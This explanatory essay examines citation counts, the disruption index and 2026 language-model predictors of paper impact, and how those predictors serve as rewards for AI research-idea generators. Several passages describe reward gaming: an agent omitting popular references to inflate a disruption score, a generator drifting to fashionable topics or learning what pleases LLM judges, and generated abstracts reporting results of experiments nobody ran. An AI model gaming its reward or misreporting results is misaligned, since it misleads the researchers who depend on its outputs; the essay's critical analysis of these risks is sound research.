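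Sometimes a citation count reflects little more than a convention. In 2008, the chemist George Sheldrick published a history of his software for working out crystal structures, and noted that users of the programs could cite the paper. Six years later, the paper had almost 38,000 citations.

The choice of database also affects how conceptual works rank. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, which founded information theory, had 10,239 citations in the Web of Science, just too few for the list, but 69,273 in Google Scholar. In Google Scholar's ranking, which also includes books, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* is seventh and Shannon's paper is ninth, and both are conceptual works. So concepts are scarce among the most-cited papers partly because books and the citations they contain are left out.

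The standard adjustment for field and year, described by Waltman, does not remove the citation advantage of methods papers, because it compares a field's methods and theory papers with the same average. An agent rewarded for lifetime citations would therefore have good reason to write software and laboratory protocols. Many of these would be very useful, but a developer who wanted new concepts would get few.

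### Influence without citations

Some ideas lose citations because they succeed. They soon enter textbooks, and authors then mention them without citing a source. Nature's account gives the example of Einstein's special theory of relativity.

In *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*, Gerow, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for influence in the text of papers instead. Their method builds on topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. According to *Blinded by the cite* in the University of Chicago Magazine, the model tracks how a field's vocabulary changes and can simulate how later writing would have developed without a given paper. The paper's influence is the difference between the simulated and actual writing.

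Gerow and colleagues found that authors who stay in one field tend to be cited more than their influence on later writing would suggest. Work that influences many topics, or that is ahead of its time, tends to be cited less than its influence would suggest. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that novel papers have their impact in other fields. However, the simulation's accuracy depends on how well the model accounts for why the vocabulary changed. A paper that adopted a new term just before it became popular could look much like the paper that made it popular.

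In 1980, the biologist Günter Blobel published a theory of how proteins reach their proper places in a cell. *A computational case study of Günter Blobel's idea of protein topogenesis* compared the language of papers that cited Blobel in the 1980s with that of papers that did not. In the second half of the decade, wording related to his definitions spread to the wider community, including authors who didn't cite his paper. They mostly didn't adopt the terms he had coined, such as "topogenic sequence", so a search for those terms would have missed this influence, as would a citation count. By the mid-1990s the wording was fading even among authors who cited Blobel, and later writing might show little trace of the idea.

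A paper can also have influence through the papers that cite it. Wang and colleagues compared highly novel papers with equally cited papers that had no new pairs. The highly novel papers had 26 percent higher odds of being cited by a later top-1-percent paper. Two papers with equal citation counts can therefore differ in how much important work they lead to.

### Citations to findings that fail to replicate

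Citations are also a poor guide to whether a finding is true. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy analyzed 80 attempts to replicate published studies. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* reports that the papers that failed to replicate had received 16 more citations a year, on average, than those that succeeded. A few very popular papers can produce a large difference in averages, however. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* finds that citations in psychology don't predict whether a study will replicate, and *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds an advantage of 3.4 citations for reproducible models from 2013 to 2020. The direction of the relationship apparently depends on the field and period.

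Waiting for failed replications to correct citation counts helps only a little. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate. The published failures were associated with an average 14 percent decline in citations over 14 years.

This evidence applies less directly to conceptual work, since nobody can rerun a definition or a framing and get a different result. Authors can also have good reason to cite a paper whose claims turned out to be wrong, such as the EPR paper, and a citation count does not separate these citations from those by authors who still believe a refuted result.

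### The disruption index

The disruption index tries to separate papers that open a new direction from papers that extend an existing one. It depends on whether the authors who cite a paper also cite the works in its reference list. If they don't, the paper seems to have replaced its sources. In the form that Lin and colleagues use, the index is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D ranges from −1 to 1.

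Suppose ten later papers cite a paper but none of its references, four cite it together with one of its references, and six cite only its references. Then D = (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3. But if one of the references is a popular methods paper that another 180 papers cite, D falls to 6 / 200 = 0.03, although the same 14 papers cite the paper in the same way.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with two papers that contributed to Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix has a D of 0.96, because later authors usually cite it without the works it built on. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on copying genetic information from RNA to DNA has a D of −0.47, because authors usually cite it along with earlier work. Overall, 61 percent of highly atypical papers are disruptive, compared with 36 percent of conventional ones.

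The index can also give high scores to conceptual papers that score low on measures of novelty. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "the market for lemons", which explained what happens when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of goods, has a D of 0.99. The median z of its journal pairs is 14, and the double-helix paper's is 4.8. Both values are positive, so neither paper is highly atypical by Lin and colleagues' definition, which shows that a new theory doesn't need an unusual reference list.

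But the index is no faster than citations, typically taking about ten years to reach 80 percent of its final value. Some of the later rise may be automatic, as Lin and colleagues expect, because authors who cite a paper decades later have less reason to cite the even older works behind it, whatever the paper contributed. A sleeping beauty could therefore score as disruptive partly because its citations came late.

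The dispute over whether science has become less disruptive also centers on changes in citation habits. In *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average disruption of papers and patents had fallen steeply over several decades. Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers D. In the example, if five of the ten papers that cite only the work had longer reference lists that included one of its sources, D would drop from 0.3 to (5 − 9) / 20 = −0.2, even though the work's contribution would be the same. Ai and colleagues also warn that the growth in citations can bias comparisons over time.

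In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues raised another objection, that missing reference lists explain the measured decline. If a database has no reference list for a paper, no later paper can count toward n_j or n_k, so D is 1 as soon as anyone cites it. They argued that such records are more common among older papers. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains when they allow for these records. Both distortions follow from the formula, so the true size of the decline is uncertain, but neither objection proves that disruption has held steady.

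A developer could avoid most of this problem by comparing only papers that have complete reference lists and come from the same year and field. But authors choose their own references, so an agent rewarded for disruption could often raise its score by leaving out popular works that others are likely to cite.

### What a longer window repairs

Counting citations over a longer period mostly corrects the bias against papers that combine distant fields. The most novel of these papers overtake other papers in citations within four years, and the moderately novel ones within nine. A fifteen-year window also gives other fields time to cite them. A reward model trained to forecast fifteen-year citations would therefore undervalue such work less than one trained on three-year counts. It would still undervalue papers that are little cited until a tool or a use for them appears several decades later.

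Counting citations over a longer period doesn't remove the advantage of methods over concepts, and may increase it. Researchers keep citing a method for as long as they use it, but they cite a theory less once everyone knows it. A longer period also wouldn't shift credit from a popular application to the original idea, or do much to correct for citations to findings that failed to replicate. For a new theory or definition, even a perfect forecast of lifetime citations would leave out its influence after people stop citing it.

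## Can a language model predict impact from the text alone?

Citation-based forecasts need at least a year of citations, and a research agent's new idea has none, so a reward model has to judge the idea from its text alone. In 2026, several groups trained language models to predict a paper's success from its title and abstract or from a summary of its idea. The models do much better than chance, but most of the evidence concerns citations from a paper's first few years, and almost none concerns papers with delayed recognition.

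### Turning publication records into labels

Training a predictor takes thousands of papers, each labeled by how well it did. Tong and colleagues label papers in pairs. Both papers in a pair have similar dates and come from the same subcategory of arXiv, an online archive used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The paper with more citations counts as the better one. They keep a pair only if the gap is at least eight citations and at least 30 percent of the higher count. Papers published through 2024 gave them 720,341 training pairs, 83 percent of them in physics. Their predictor, Scientific Judge, reads the title, abstract and date of each paper, writes out its reasoning and picks one of the two. In training it receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

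*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) sorts computer science papers into five classes by citations per year. The lowest class ends at about 0.3 citations a year, and the highest starts at 40. Another language model first reduces each paper to a research goal and a description of the idea, leaving out the results. That is closer to what an agent has before it runs an experiment. The abstracts that Scientific Judge compares usually mention results, so some of its success may come from recognizing good results rather than good ideas.

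Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, train a model to write peer reviews with a rating that matches later citations. The model first learns from human reviews of machine learning papers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its ratings with the reward

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7

where r is the model's rating from 1 to 10 and c the paper's citations. By this formula, a paper with 50 citations deserves a 10. If the model gives a 7 to a paper without citations, the formula yields −2.6, which Rasool and colleagues raise to their minimum of 1. A rating of 1 would have earned 8.2. So if a good paper's citations start late, the training pushes its rating down as far as it will go.

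*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses journal tiers instead of citations as the prediction target. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and the model has to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing. Gong and colleagues object to citations because they take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. A journal's tier is known on the day of publication, but it reflects what editors wanted, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors. The tiers also depend indirectly on citations, since in seven of the eight fields the experts checked them against citation metrics.

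### How accurate the predictions are

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in its training data. In each pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The model was shown each pair in both orders and had to pick the more cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Scientific Judge scored 82.7 percent, up from 69.7 percent before the training.

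GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 81.6 percent without special training. The difference between it and Scientific Judge is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5 to 83.5 percent), while Scientific Judge did better in physics (81.2 to 77.4) and mathematics (89.7 to 84.8). Scientific Judge's training apparently brought a fairly small model up to the level of a strong one, but not clearly beyond it. The wide citation gaps also make the test easier than the choices a reward model would face, since an agent's attempts at the same task may be much closer in merit.

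The predictor built by Kale and colleagues put 48.0 percent of about 7,500 test papers in exactly the right class, where guessing would get about 20 percent, and it was within one class for 90.6 percent. The rank correlation between predicted and actual class was 0.756, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5. Among papers from 1980, the correlation between citations in the first three years and the total after 31 years was about the same, at 0.76. But the predictor's correlation would probably be lower on a sample with the usual mixture of papers. Kale and colleagues sampled papers to make the classes nearly equal, so papers with at least 40 citations a year make up 17 percent of the test, far more than in the literature. This makes prediction easier because very successful and very unsuccessful papers are easy to tell apart.

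ReviewGuard has the highest correlation of all, but its main test is the most doubtful. Rasool and colleagues found 2,365 papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. On 1,000 of these, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers. However, the researchers chose the 1,000 most-cited papers, so they selected the test set by the quantity the model had to predict. An editor could not do this at the time of review. The selection also removes papers that looked promising but then drew few citations, and an editor would need to know how often the model overrates those.

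On all 2,365 papers, the correlation drops to 0.612. Rasool and colleagues attribute the drop to noise among rarely cited papers, and they don't report the reviewers' correlation for the full set. On the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, the correlation is 0.427, compared with 0.18 for the reviewers.

The reviewers' correlation of 0.492 is puzzling because their average rating was 5.32 for the most-cited hundred papers in the main test and 5.06 for the least-cited hundred, with no steady trend in between. Such flat averages would normally go with a correlation much nearer zero. Reviewers also rate soundness and clarity, and nobody had asked them to forecast citations. ReviewGuard gave a rating of at least 7 to 10.2 percent of the high-impact rejected papers, compared with 1.8 percent for the reviewers. That is a real improvement if it holds up, but the model still missed about nine in ten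 of these papers.

Gong and colleagues trained several models for each field, and the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. Random guessing would give 25 percent. In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Excluding ties, the experts' majority vote was right 41.6 percent of the time, while the best trained model reached 59.2 percent and eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 percent. Across the eight fields, the trained models were right 94.6 percent of the time on the tenth of papers where they were most confident.

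The management papers came from only 19 journals, so a model could reach such scores partly by learning which topics each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, the untrained models would not score close to chance. This doesn't rule out surface cues, because a model might need training on several thousand labeled examples to learn them.

### How old the citations are

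Two benchmarks test forecasts without training a predictor. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has general-purpose models pick which of four papers from the same 2025 conference on language processing will have the most citations. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scores a language model's ideas by looking for similar papers published over the following 30 months. Each idea gets the score of its most successful match, with citations counting for 60 percent and publication at a top conference for 40 percent. An idea without a match scores zero.

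| Source | What the label records | Age of the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, training pairs | which of two papers has more citations | about 1 year for the newest papers, possibly over 30 for the oldest |
| Tong and colleagues, test on 2025 papers | which of two papers has more citations | 7 to 19 months |
| Kale and colleagues | citations per year, in five classes | 1 to 16 years |
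| Rasool and colleagues | citations, converted to a rating | 2 years, or 1 to 7 years (they give both) |
| Gong and colleagues | journal tier | no citations in the label |
| Ye and colleagues | which of four papers has the most citations | a few months |
| Jiang | success of the most similar later paper | up to 30 months |

Scientific Judge's test on new papers measures how well the model picks quick successes. It was right on 83.1 percent of 904 pairs from 2025, all published after its training data ended. Tong and colleagues took the citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the papers were seven to 19 months old. In physics and computer science, the winner of each pair had by then gained at least 32 more citations than the loser. Tong and colleagues define impact as the citations a paper can expect over unlimited time, which is very different from the early count for a paper that starts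 slowly.

Rasool and colleagues call their target long-term impact and instruct the model to judge a paper's influence over the next five to ten years, but they describe their citation counts as covering two years after publication. Elsewhere they say test papers had one to three years of citations and training papers three to seven. They collected the counts in December 2025, so a paper submitted in 2025 can't have had two full years. A two-year window would be too short to capture the citation advantage of highly novel papers, which didn't appear until the fourth year in the study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan.

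Kale and colleagues include no papers from after 2024, so that each has had some time to gather citations by 10 March 2026. But their measure, citations per year, ignores when the citations arrived. Suppose a paper from early 2010 went uncited for ten years and then drew 60 citations a year for six. It averages 360 / 16, or 22.5 a year, which puts it in the second-highest class. A paper from December 2024 with 60 citations in its first 15 months averages 48 a year, which puts it in the top class. The ten uncited years lower the first paper's average, even though it might be by far the more important of the two.

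The benchmarks' short windows also matter. Ye and colleagues counted citations in November 2025, a few months after the conferences, and left out a third conference because it was too recent. In *HindSight*, Jiang also had another language model rate 100 ideas that an AI system had developed from earlier literature. Ideas it rated as more novel tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.29), as did ideas it expected to have more impact (−0.22). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

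That may be true, and many of the ideas that scored zero were vague. But the method also gives novel ideas low scores, because an idea scores only if somebody publishes something similar within 30 months. Takeda and Shiraishi's 1994 study of silicon sheets, which drew almost no citations for nearly 15 years, would probably have scored close to zero. Jiang acknowledges a bias toward conformity and considers it an acceptable trade-off.

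### Mature labels and leaked outcomes

A developer who wanted labels that reflect long-term impact could use older papers, whose citations have had decades to accumulate. But a language model's training text probably includes those papers, along with later work that cites them, textbooks that explain them and articles on their history. A current model could predict the EPR paper's success from its abstract by recalling the paper's reputation, without judging the work itself.

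A fair test uses only papers the model can't have seen, which limits how long those papers have had to collect citations. If a model's training text ends at date T and developers count citations at date C, that time is at most C − T. Scientific Judge's main base models came out in the summer of 2025, and the latest citation counts are from July 2026, which leaves about a year. With counts from 2026, a fair test over fifteen years would need a model whose training text ends by 2011, and one over the EPR paper's 59 years would need text that ends by 1967. Training a model only on old text is one possible remedy, but none of these predictors was trained that way.

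Hiding titles and names wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's training data can also include what later happened to a topic. A model trained on recent text, which includes a great deal about graphene, could give the 1994 study of silicon sheets a high score because its topic later became popular, which no reader in 1994 could have known.

Tong and colleagues made the most convincing check for leaks by looking separately at 194 pairs of papers published from September to December 2025, after both of their main base models had been released. Training raised the larger model's accuracy on these from 69.6 to 81.4 percent, about the same gain as on papers from earlier in the year. The model's training data can't have included these papers or anything about their reception. The model also does about as well on 2025 papers as in the main test, which suggests that memory of individual papers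 doesn't inflate the main result by much. This is reassuring for ordinary papers but less so for famous sleeping beauties, which later authors discuss far more than the average preprint.

Other designs leave more room for leaks. Kale and colleagues split their papers by year and citation class but not by date, so the predictor is trained and tested on papers from the same years, and any of them could have been in its base model's training text. Rasool and colleagues split by date, but their base model came out in 2024 and several of their showcase papers were submissions to a 2024 conference, so these may have been in its training text too. Their leading example is the paper on MMBench, a set of test questions for models that handle images and text. The paper now has 1,618 citations. Human reviewers gave it 5.25 on average, and ReviewGuard gave it 7.70.

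*HindSight* has a mistake in its dates. Ideas were supposed to draw only on literature from before June 2023, but the model that proposed them was trained on text up to December 2023. Its training text could therefore have included papers from the first six months of the period it was meant to anticipate. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin against leaks, but they make leaks possible.

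Ye and colleagues argue that only papers published after a model's training cutoff can rule out memorization. They tried to measure its effect by asking models to predict conference awards for older and newer papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.2 percent on the older papers and 29.5 percent on the newer ones, as one would expect if it remembered past winners. But seven of the eleven models did better on the newer papers. Several of those seven scored below 5 percent on the older ones, where random guessing among the four award tiers would give 25 percent, so something other than memory must have affected the scores. Even the newer papers may not rule out memorization for GPT-5.2, because its training text runs to the end of August 2025 and both conferences used for the citation forecasts had taken place by then.

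### Ideas or fashionable topics?

A title and abstract reveal a paper's topic, and some topics attract many more citations than others. A model could probably predict a good share of 2025's citations just from what researchers were excited about that year, but this information would be a poor guide to work that is ahead of its time.

Tong and colleagues print one example of Scientific Judge's reasoning, in which the model compares two papers from late July 2025. One is on an algorithm for training language models, and the other is on generating instructions to train them with. The model correctly picks the first. Its stated reasons include the topic's relevance, wider research trends and "citation momentum". Another is that training algorithms stay useful for longer than methods of producing data. Popularity is plainly among these stated reasons, though a model's written reasoning isn't always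 the real basis for its answer.

To see whether authors or topics explain the results, Tong and colleagues built two further tests. One has 541 pairs of papers, with each pair linked to the same computer science professor and dating from the same quarter. The other has 245 pairs of texts that are similar in meaning, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. In both tests, the trained models beat their untrained versions by 8 to 12 percentage points. Neither recognizing a famous laboratory's style nor preferring one broad topic to another can therefore explain the whole gain.

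The topic test matches papers only loosely, though. The median similarity of the pairs is about 0.75, where 1 would mean that the two texts are indistinguishable to the comparing model. Two papers on image generation could meet the requirement even if only one uses a technique that everyone is about to adopt. The tests also cover only the improvement from training. The larger untrained model already scores about 70 percent on the main test, and nobody has shown how much of that comes from the popularity of the topics.

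Results across fields suggest that the model also learns something more general. After training on computer science papers alone, Scientific Judge improved from 64.4 to 70.9 percent in physics, where fashions in computer science shouldn't help. It may have learned, for example, that broadly useful methods draw more citations than narrow results, which would fit the fact that methods papers dominate the most-cited work. Training on all fields raised the physics score to 81.2 percent. The extra ten points could come from knowledge of physics, knowledge of its popular topics, or almost ten times as much training data. On 160 pairs from bioRxiv, a separate archive for biology preprints, the version trained on all fields gained less than six points.

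Scientific Judge also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3 percent of 599 pairs, although it was trained only on citations. Tong and colleagues see this as a sign that its judgment generalizes, but the model could also have learned what catches people's interest quickly. Well-cited papers tend to get more online attention, so the result fits both explanations.

Kale and colleagues argue that pairwise comparison of papers with different aims makes the predictor sensitive to popular topics, and that a predictor should judge an idea in light of a stated goal. That seems right, but their own data don't fully separate the idea from the goal, because each goal comes from one paper and is paired with one idea. A model could therefore predict the citation class largely from the goal. Showing that it judges ideas would require several real attempts at the same goal that ended up in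 different citation classes.

A model's learned standard for judging papers can go out of date. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers from after June 2025. It was right 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent papers. Chance would give 25 percent, so the older model's advantage over chance was about a third smaller, though its training set was also smaller. It put far too many papers in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. Much of what it had learned still held after five years, but delayed papers can take several decades to be recognized, and nobody has measured how such a model performs over that span.

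### No test on sleeping beauties

None of these six works reports a test on sleeping beauties. Tong and colleagues list delayed impact as a limitation, because some papers receive few citations at first and become highly influential later, and suggest that modeling how citations develop over time may help. Ye and colleagues warn that their measures may under-represent contributions whose impact comes slowly. Gong and colleagues say that their models may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

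The overall accuracy figures can't replace such a test. About 5 papers in 10,000 are sleeping beauties by Miura and colleagues' definition, so the 2,000 papers in Scientific Judge's main test would include about one. The test favors well-cited papers, so there might be more. If all 1,000 winners were among the top 5 percent of their fields, about ten would be sleeping beauties. The model could get all ten of those pairs wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The papers from 2025 are too recent to include any sleeping beauties that have awoken.

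The training pairs can also be mislabeled. In the citation model of Wang, Song and Barabási, a weak paper can lead a strong but slow one by 34 citations to 13 after ten years and still end up far behind. If Tong and colleagues counted citations at year ten, the gap would be large enough to include the pair, and the predictor would be trained to prefer the weaker paper. At year 30 the slow paper leads by 66 to 47, but that gap is 29 percent of the higher count, just short of the required 30 percent. The pair would then be left out of the data until the slow paper pulled further ahead.

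A direct test would be easy to set up. It would pair known sleeping beauties with papers from the same field and year that drew equally few citations at first and stayed little cited, then ask a model to pick the sleeping beauty in each pair. With today's models, a failure would be more informative than a success, because a model might succeed only by having seen the papers' later recognition in its training data. If it failed, it would be unable to recognize these papers even with the help of hindsight.

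## What happens when predicted impact is used to train an idea generator?

Tong et al. and Kale et al. each used their citation predictor as a reward model to train a language model to propose research ideas with high predicted citation counts. Other language models rated the trained generators' ideas above those of the untrained ones. But neither group carried out any of the ideas, and other experiments show that an idea can look much better as a proposal than it turns out to be.

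Both groups have a case for learning from citations. Tong and colleagues point out that developers already train research agents to search the literature and run experiments. Those skills concern how to do research, not which research is worth doing. Human ratings of what is worth doing reflect individual preferences, while citations are plentiful and record the verdict of a whole community. Kale and colleagues add that most idea generators aim at qualities anyone can judge at once, such as novelty and clarity, which reveal little about whether others will use an idea. (*TIGER* (2026) learns from researchers' taste instead.)

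Tong and colleagues also appeal to David Hume, who thought that good critics together could set a standard for everyone else's taste. But Hume put great weight on durability, and his example was Homer, whom readers still admired after two thousand years. A citation count from a paper's first few years doesn't measure that kind of lasting admiration.

### Scientific Thinker's training loop

Tong and colleagues' generator, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a seed paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. A small version of Scientific Judge, their citation predictor, then compares all 28 pairs of ideas. In each pair, it picks the idea it predicts would get more citations if both appeared at the same time. An idea's reward is its win rate, the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Group relative policy optimization then turns the win rates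 into advantages and uses them to update the generator. One pass through the 4,000 seed papers produces 32,000 ideas and 112,000 comparisons.

For example, in a group of four ideas, the average win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.373, so the top idea, with a win rate of 1, has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.373, or about 1.34.

| Idea | Comparisons won | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
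| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate is always 0.5, however good the ideas are. If all four are poor, A still gets +1.34 and the model learns to write more ideas like it, while D still gets −1.34 even if all four are excellent. The average reward can't rise during training, so the only way to detect progress is to compare the generator with another model.

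An idea that the judge finds less fashionable than the other three in its group loses to all of them and gets −1.34. That penalty recurs each time the model proposes the idea alongside three that the judge prefers, until the model rarely proposes it. The penalty is the same whether the judge rates the idea as hopeless or only slightly less promising than C. An idea as slow to gain citations as the EPR argument would probably rank last, as D does, even if the judge forecast ten-year citations perfectly.

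A reward based on win rates also discourages long shots. Suppose one idea has a 1 percent chance of 10,000 citations and will otherwise get none, while another is certain to get 50. The long shot averages 100 citations, twice as many as the safe idea. But a judge predicting which idea will get more citations should pick the safe one, and will be right 99 times in 100. Tong and colleagues define a generator's ability as the expected impact of its ideas, which makes the long shot the better idea, but their reward would train the model to avoid it.

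The choice of seed papers favors quick success as well. The training seeds were papers from January to July 2025 that already had many citations, so the model was never trained on neglected work. Its instructions also allow it to leave the seed paper's topic, so it can improve its win rate by moving toward a more popular one.

### How Scientific Thinker performed

Tong and colleagues trained a larger and a smaller version of the idea generator. For each of 200 seed papers, the trained model and its untrained counterpart each proposed an idea, and three strong general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which would get more citations. The larger trained model won 81.5 percent of these comparisons and the smaller one won 76.5 percent. On 200 seed papers from later in 2025, they won 83.0 and 76.0 percent.

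The larger version also competed against the three strong models. It won 54.2 percent of the time on average, up from 30.3 percent before training. It won most contests against GPT-5.2 (61.0 percent) and GLM-5 (58.5 percent) but fewer than half against Gemini 3 Pro (43.0 percent). The same three models were the judges, so in every contest one judge had produced one of the competing ideas.

Much of the improvement didn't require training the judge on citations. Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment using a language model without this training as the judge, and the resulting generator still beat the original in 73.0 percent of contests. An even match would be 50 percent, so this judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. On the later seed papers, it produced 20.5 of 33 points. The judge's general training probably included some information about citations, but the generator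 may also have learned a good deal about what makes language models rate an abstract highly.

The three evaluators were given the same question as the reward model in training, so the 81.5 percent shows that the generator learned to write ideas that a small judge favors and that three larger judges favor too. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that it identifies the more cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. That accuracy may not carry over to Scientific Thinker's abstracts, which report the results of experiments that nobody ran, whereas real abstracts usually describe completed research. One of the invented abstracts describes MarketFlow, a system for financial reasoning, and states that it makes fewer errors than existing models. The untrained model's abstracts contain similar statements, so the invented results don't explain why the trained model wins.

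The evaluators' stated reasons also suggest they were predicting quick citations. Gemini 3 Pro preferred MarketFlow partly for its "trending, scalable methodologies". In another example, GLM-5 chose an idea for changing a reward function because researchers adopt and cite such changes faster than those that require retraining a model. That may well be true, but it is a reason to expect early citations rather than lasting ones.

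### A generator with a fixed goal

The generator that Kale and colleagues trained starts from a research goal, such as finding cracks in photographs of pavement, and describes a way to reach it. It first learned to imitate the ideas in about 35,000 computer science papers. Reinforcement learning followed, with four ideas per goal. The citation predictor put each idea in one of five classes, numbered from 0 for the least cited to 4 for the most cited, and the reward was

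reward = 5 × class / 4

This reward depends on an idea's predicted class, not only on how the idea compares with the rest of its group. If the predictor puts four poor ideas in the lowest class, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. But the algorithm still divides by the standard deviation within the group, so if the predictor puts one of the four a single class higher, that idea's advantage is +1.73.

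Fixing the goal prevents the generator from raising its reward by switching to a fashionable problem, as Scientific Thinker can. A popular goal raises the predicted class of all four ideas, and much of that effect disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. This matters because the goal alone predicts much of a paper's success. Kale and colleagues found that a simple model using only the words in the goal reached a rank correlation of 0.51 with the citation class, and adding the words of the idea raised this to only 0.55. Their own predictor does much better overall, but they didn't test how well it ranks different ideas for the same goal, which the training depends on.

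They also trained the predictor and the generator on separate papers. Otherwise, the generator might have earned high rewards by reproducing ideas whose citation class the predictor had memorized.

In the final test, three language models compared generated ideas with the ideas in 7,472 real papers that had the same goals. The models were given each real paper's citation class and instructed to call a generated idea impactful only if its expected contribution was at least comparable to the real idea's, and to answer no when in doubt.

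| Evaluator | Untrained model | After imitating papers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the final generator, so the direction of the change is fairly certain. The share of its ideas that succeed is less certain, because GPT-4.1 accepted four times as many of them as GPT-5.1 did. Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to matching a highly cited paper, but their figures are inconsistent. With 3,860 successes spread over five nearly equal classes, their formula can't give less than about 0.93, but they report 0.763.

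This test is less circular than the one for Scientific Thinker, because the evaluators compared the generated ideas with a real one instead of predicting citations. But they had to look for specific ideas, and the main change Kale and colleagues noticed after training was that the ideas became more specific. The final generator's ideas name more components and describe more steps. Some of that detail may be useful, but some of it is made up. Its proposal for detecting faked faces describes a system called MAViT and reports state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built MAViT and the instructions had told the model not to make such claims. Kale and colleagues still present the proposal as an example of an impactful idea.

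### Can language models tell which generator is better?

Both results depend on language models as judges, and some evidence suggests that such judges can rate the wrong generator higher. In the *HindSight* benchmark, Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that consulted earlier papers with 100 from the same model working without them. A language model gave the two sets nearly the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but rated the ideas written without the literature higher on expected impact (8.17 against 7.87). However, 81 percent of the literature-based ideas resembled a paper that appeared in the next 30 months, compared with 42 percent of the others. The literature-based ideas also scored 2.5 times as high on average on a measure of how well the matching papers did.

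The benchmark is biased toward conformity, so it can't prove that the literature-based ideas were better. But it shows that a judge's forecast of impact can be the opposite of what happens over the next few years. Jiang warns that training generators to score well with such judges could produce impressive but empty ideas. Neither of the two systems had been trained on citations, so the warning is untested for Scientific Thinker.

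Language models may also focus on different aspects of a paper than experts do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which language models' reviews focused on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews did.

### From proposals to finished projects

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how far judgments of proposals can be trusted. The study used ideas about prompting language models that experts had already scored for an earlier study. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned one idea from a preferred topic and spent about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects. Neither group knew which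 ideas came from humans and which from the AI system.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Once carried out, they scored lower on all four, although with so few projects this difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and by a statistically significant margin.

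Scores for proposals also barely predicted which projects would turn out well. For overall quality, the correlation between an idea's two scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas this is still compatible with no relationship. In this sample, a reward model that perfectly reproduced the experts' proposal scores would have been nearly useless for finding the ideas that worked.

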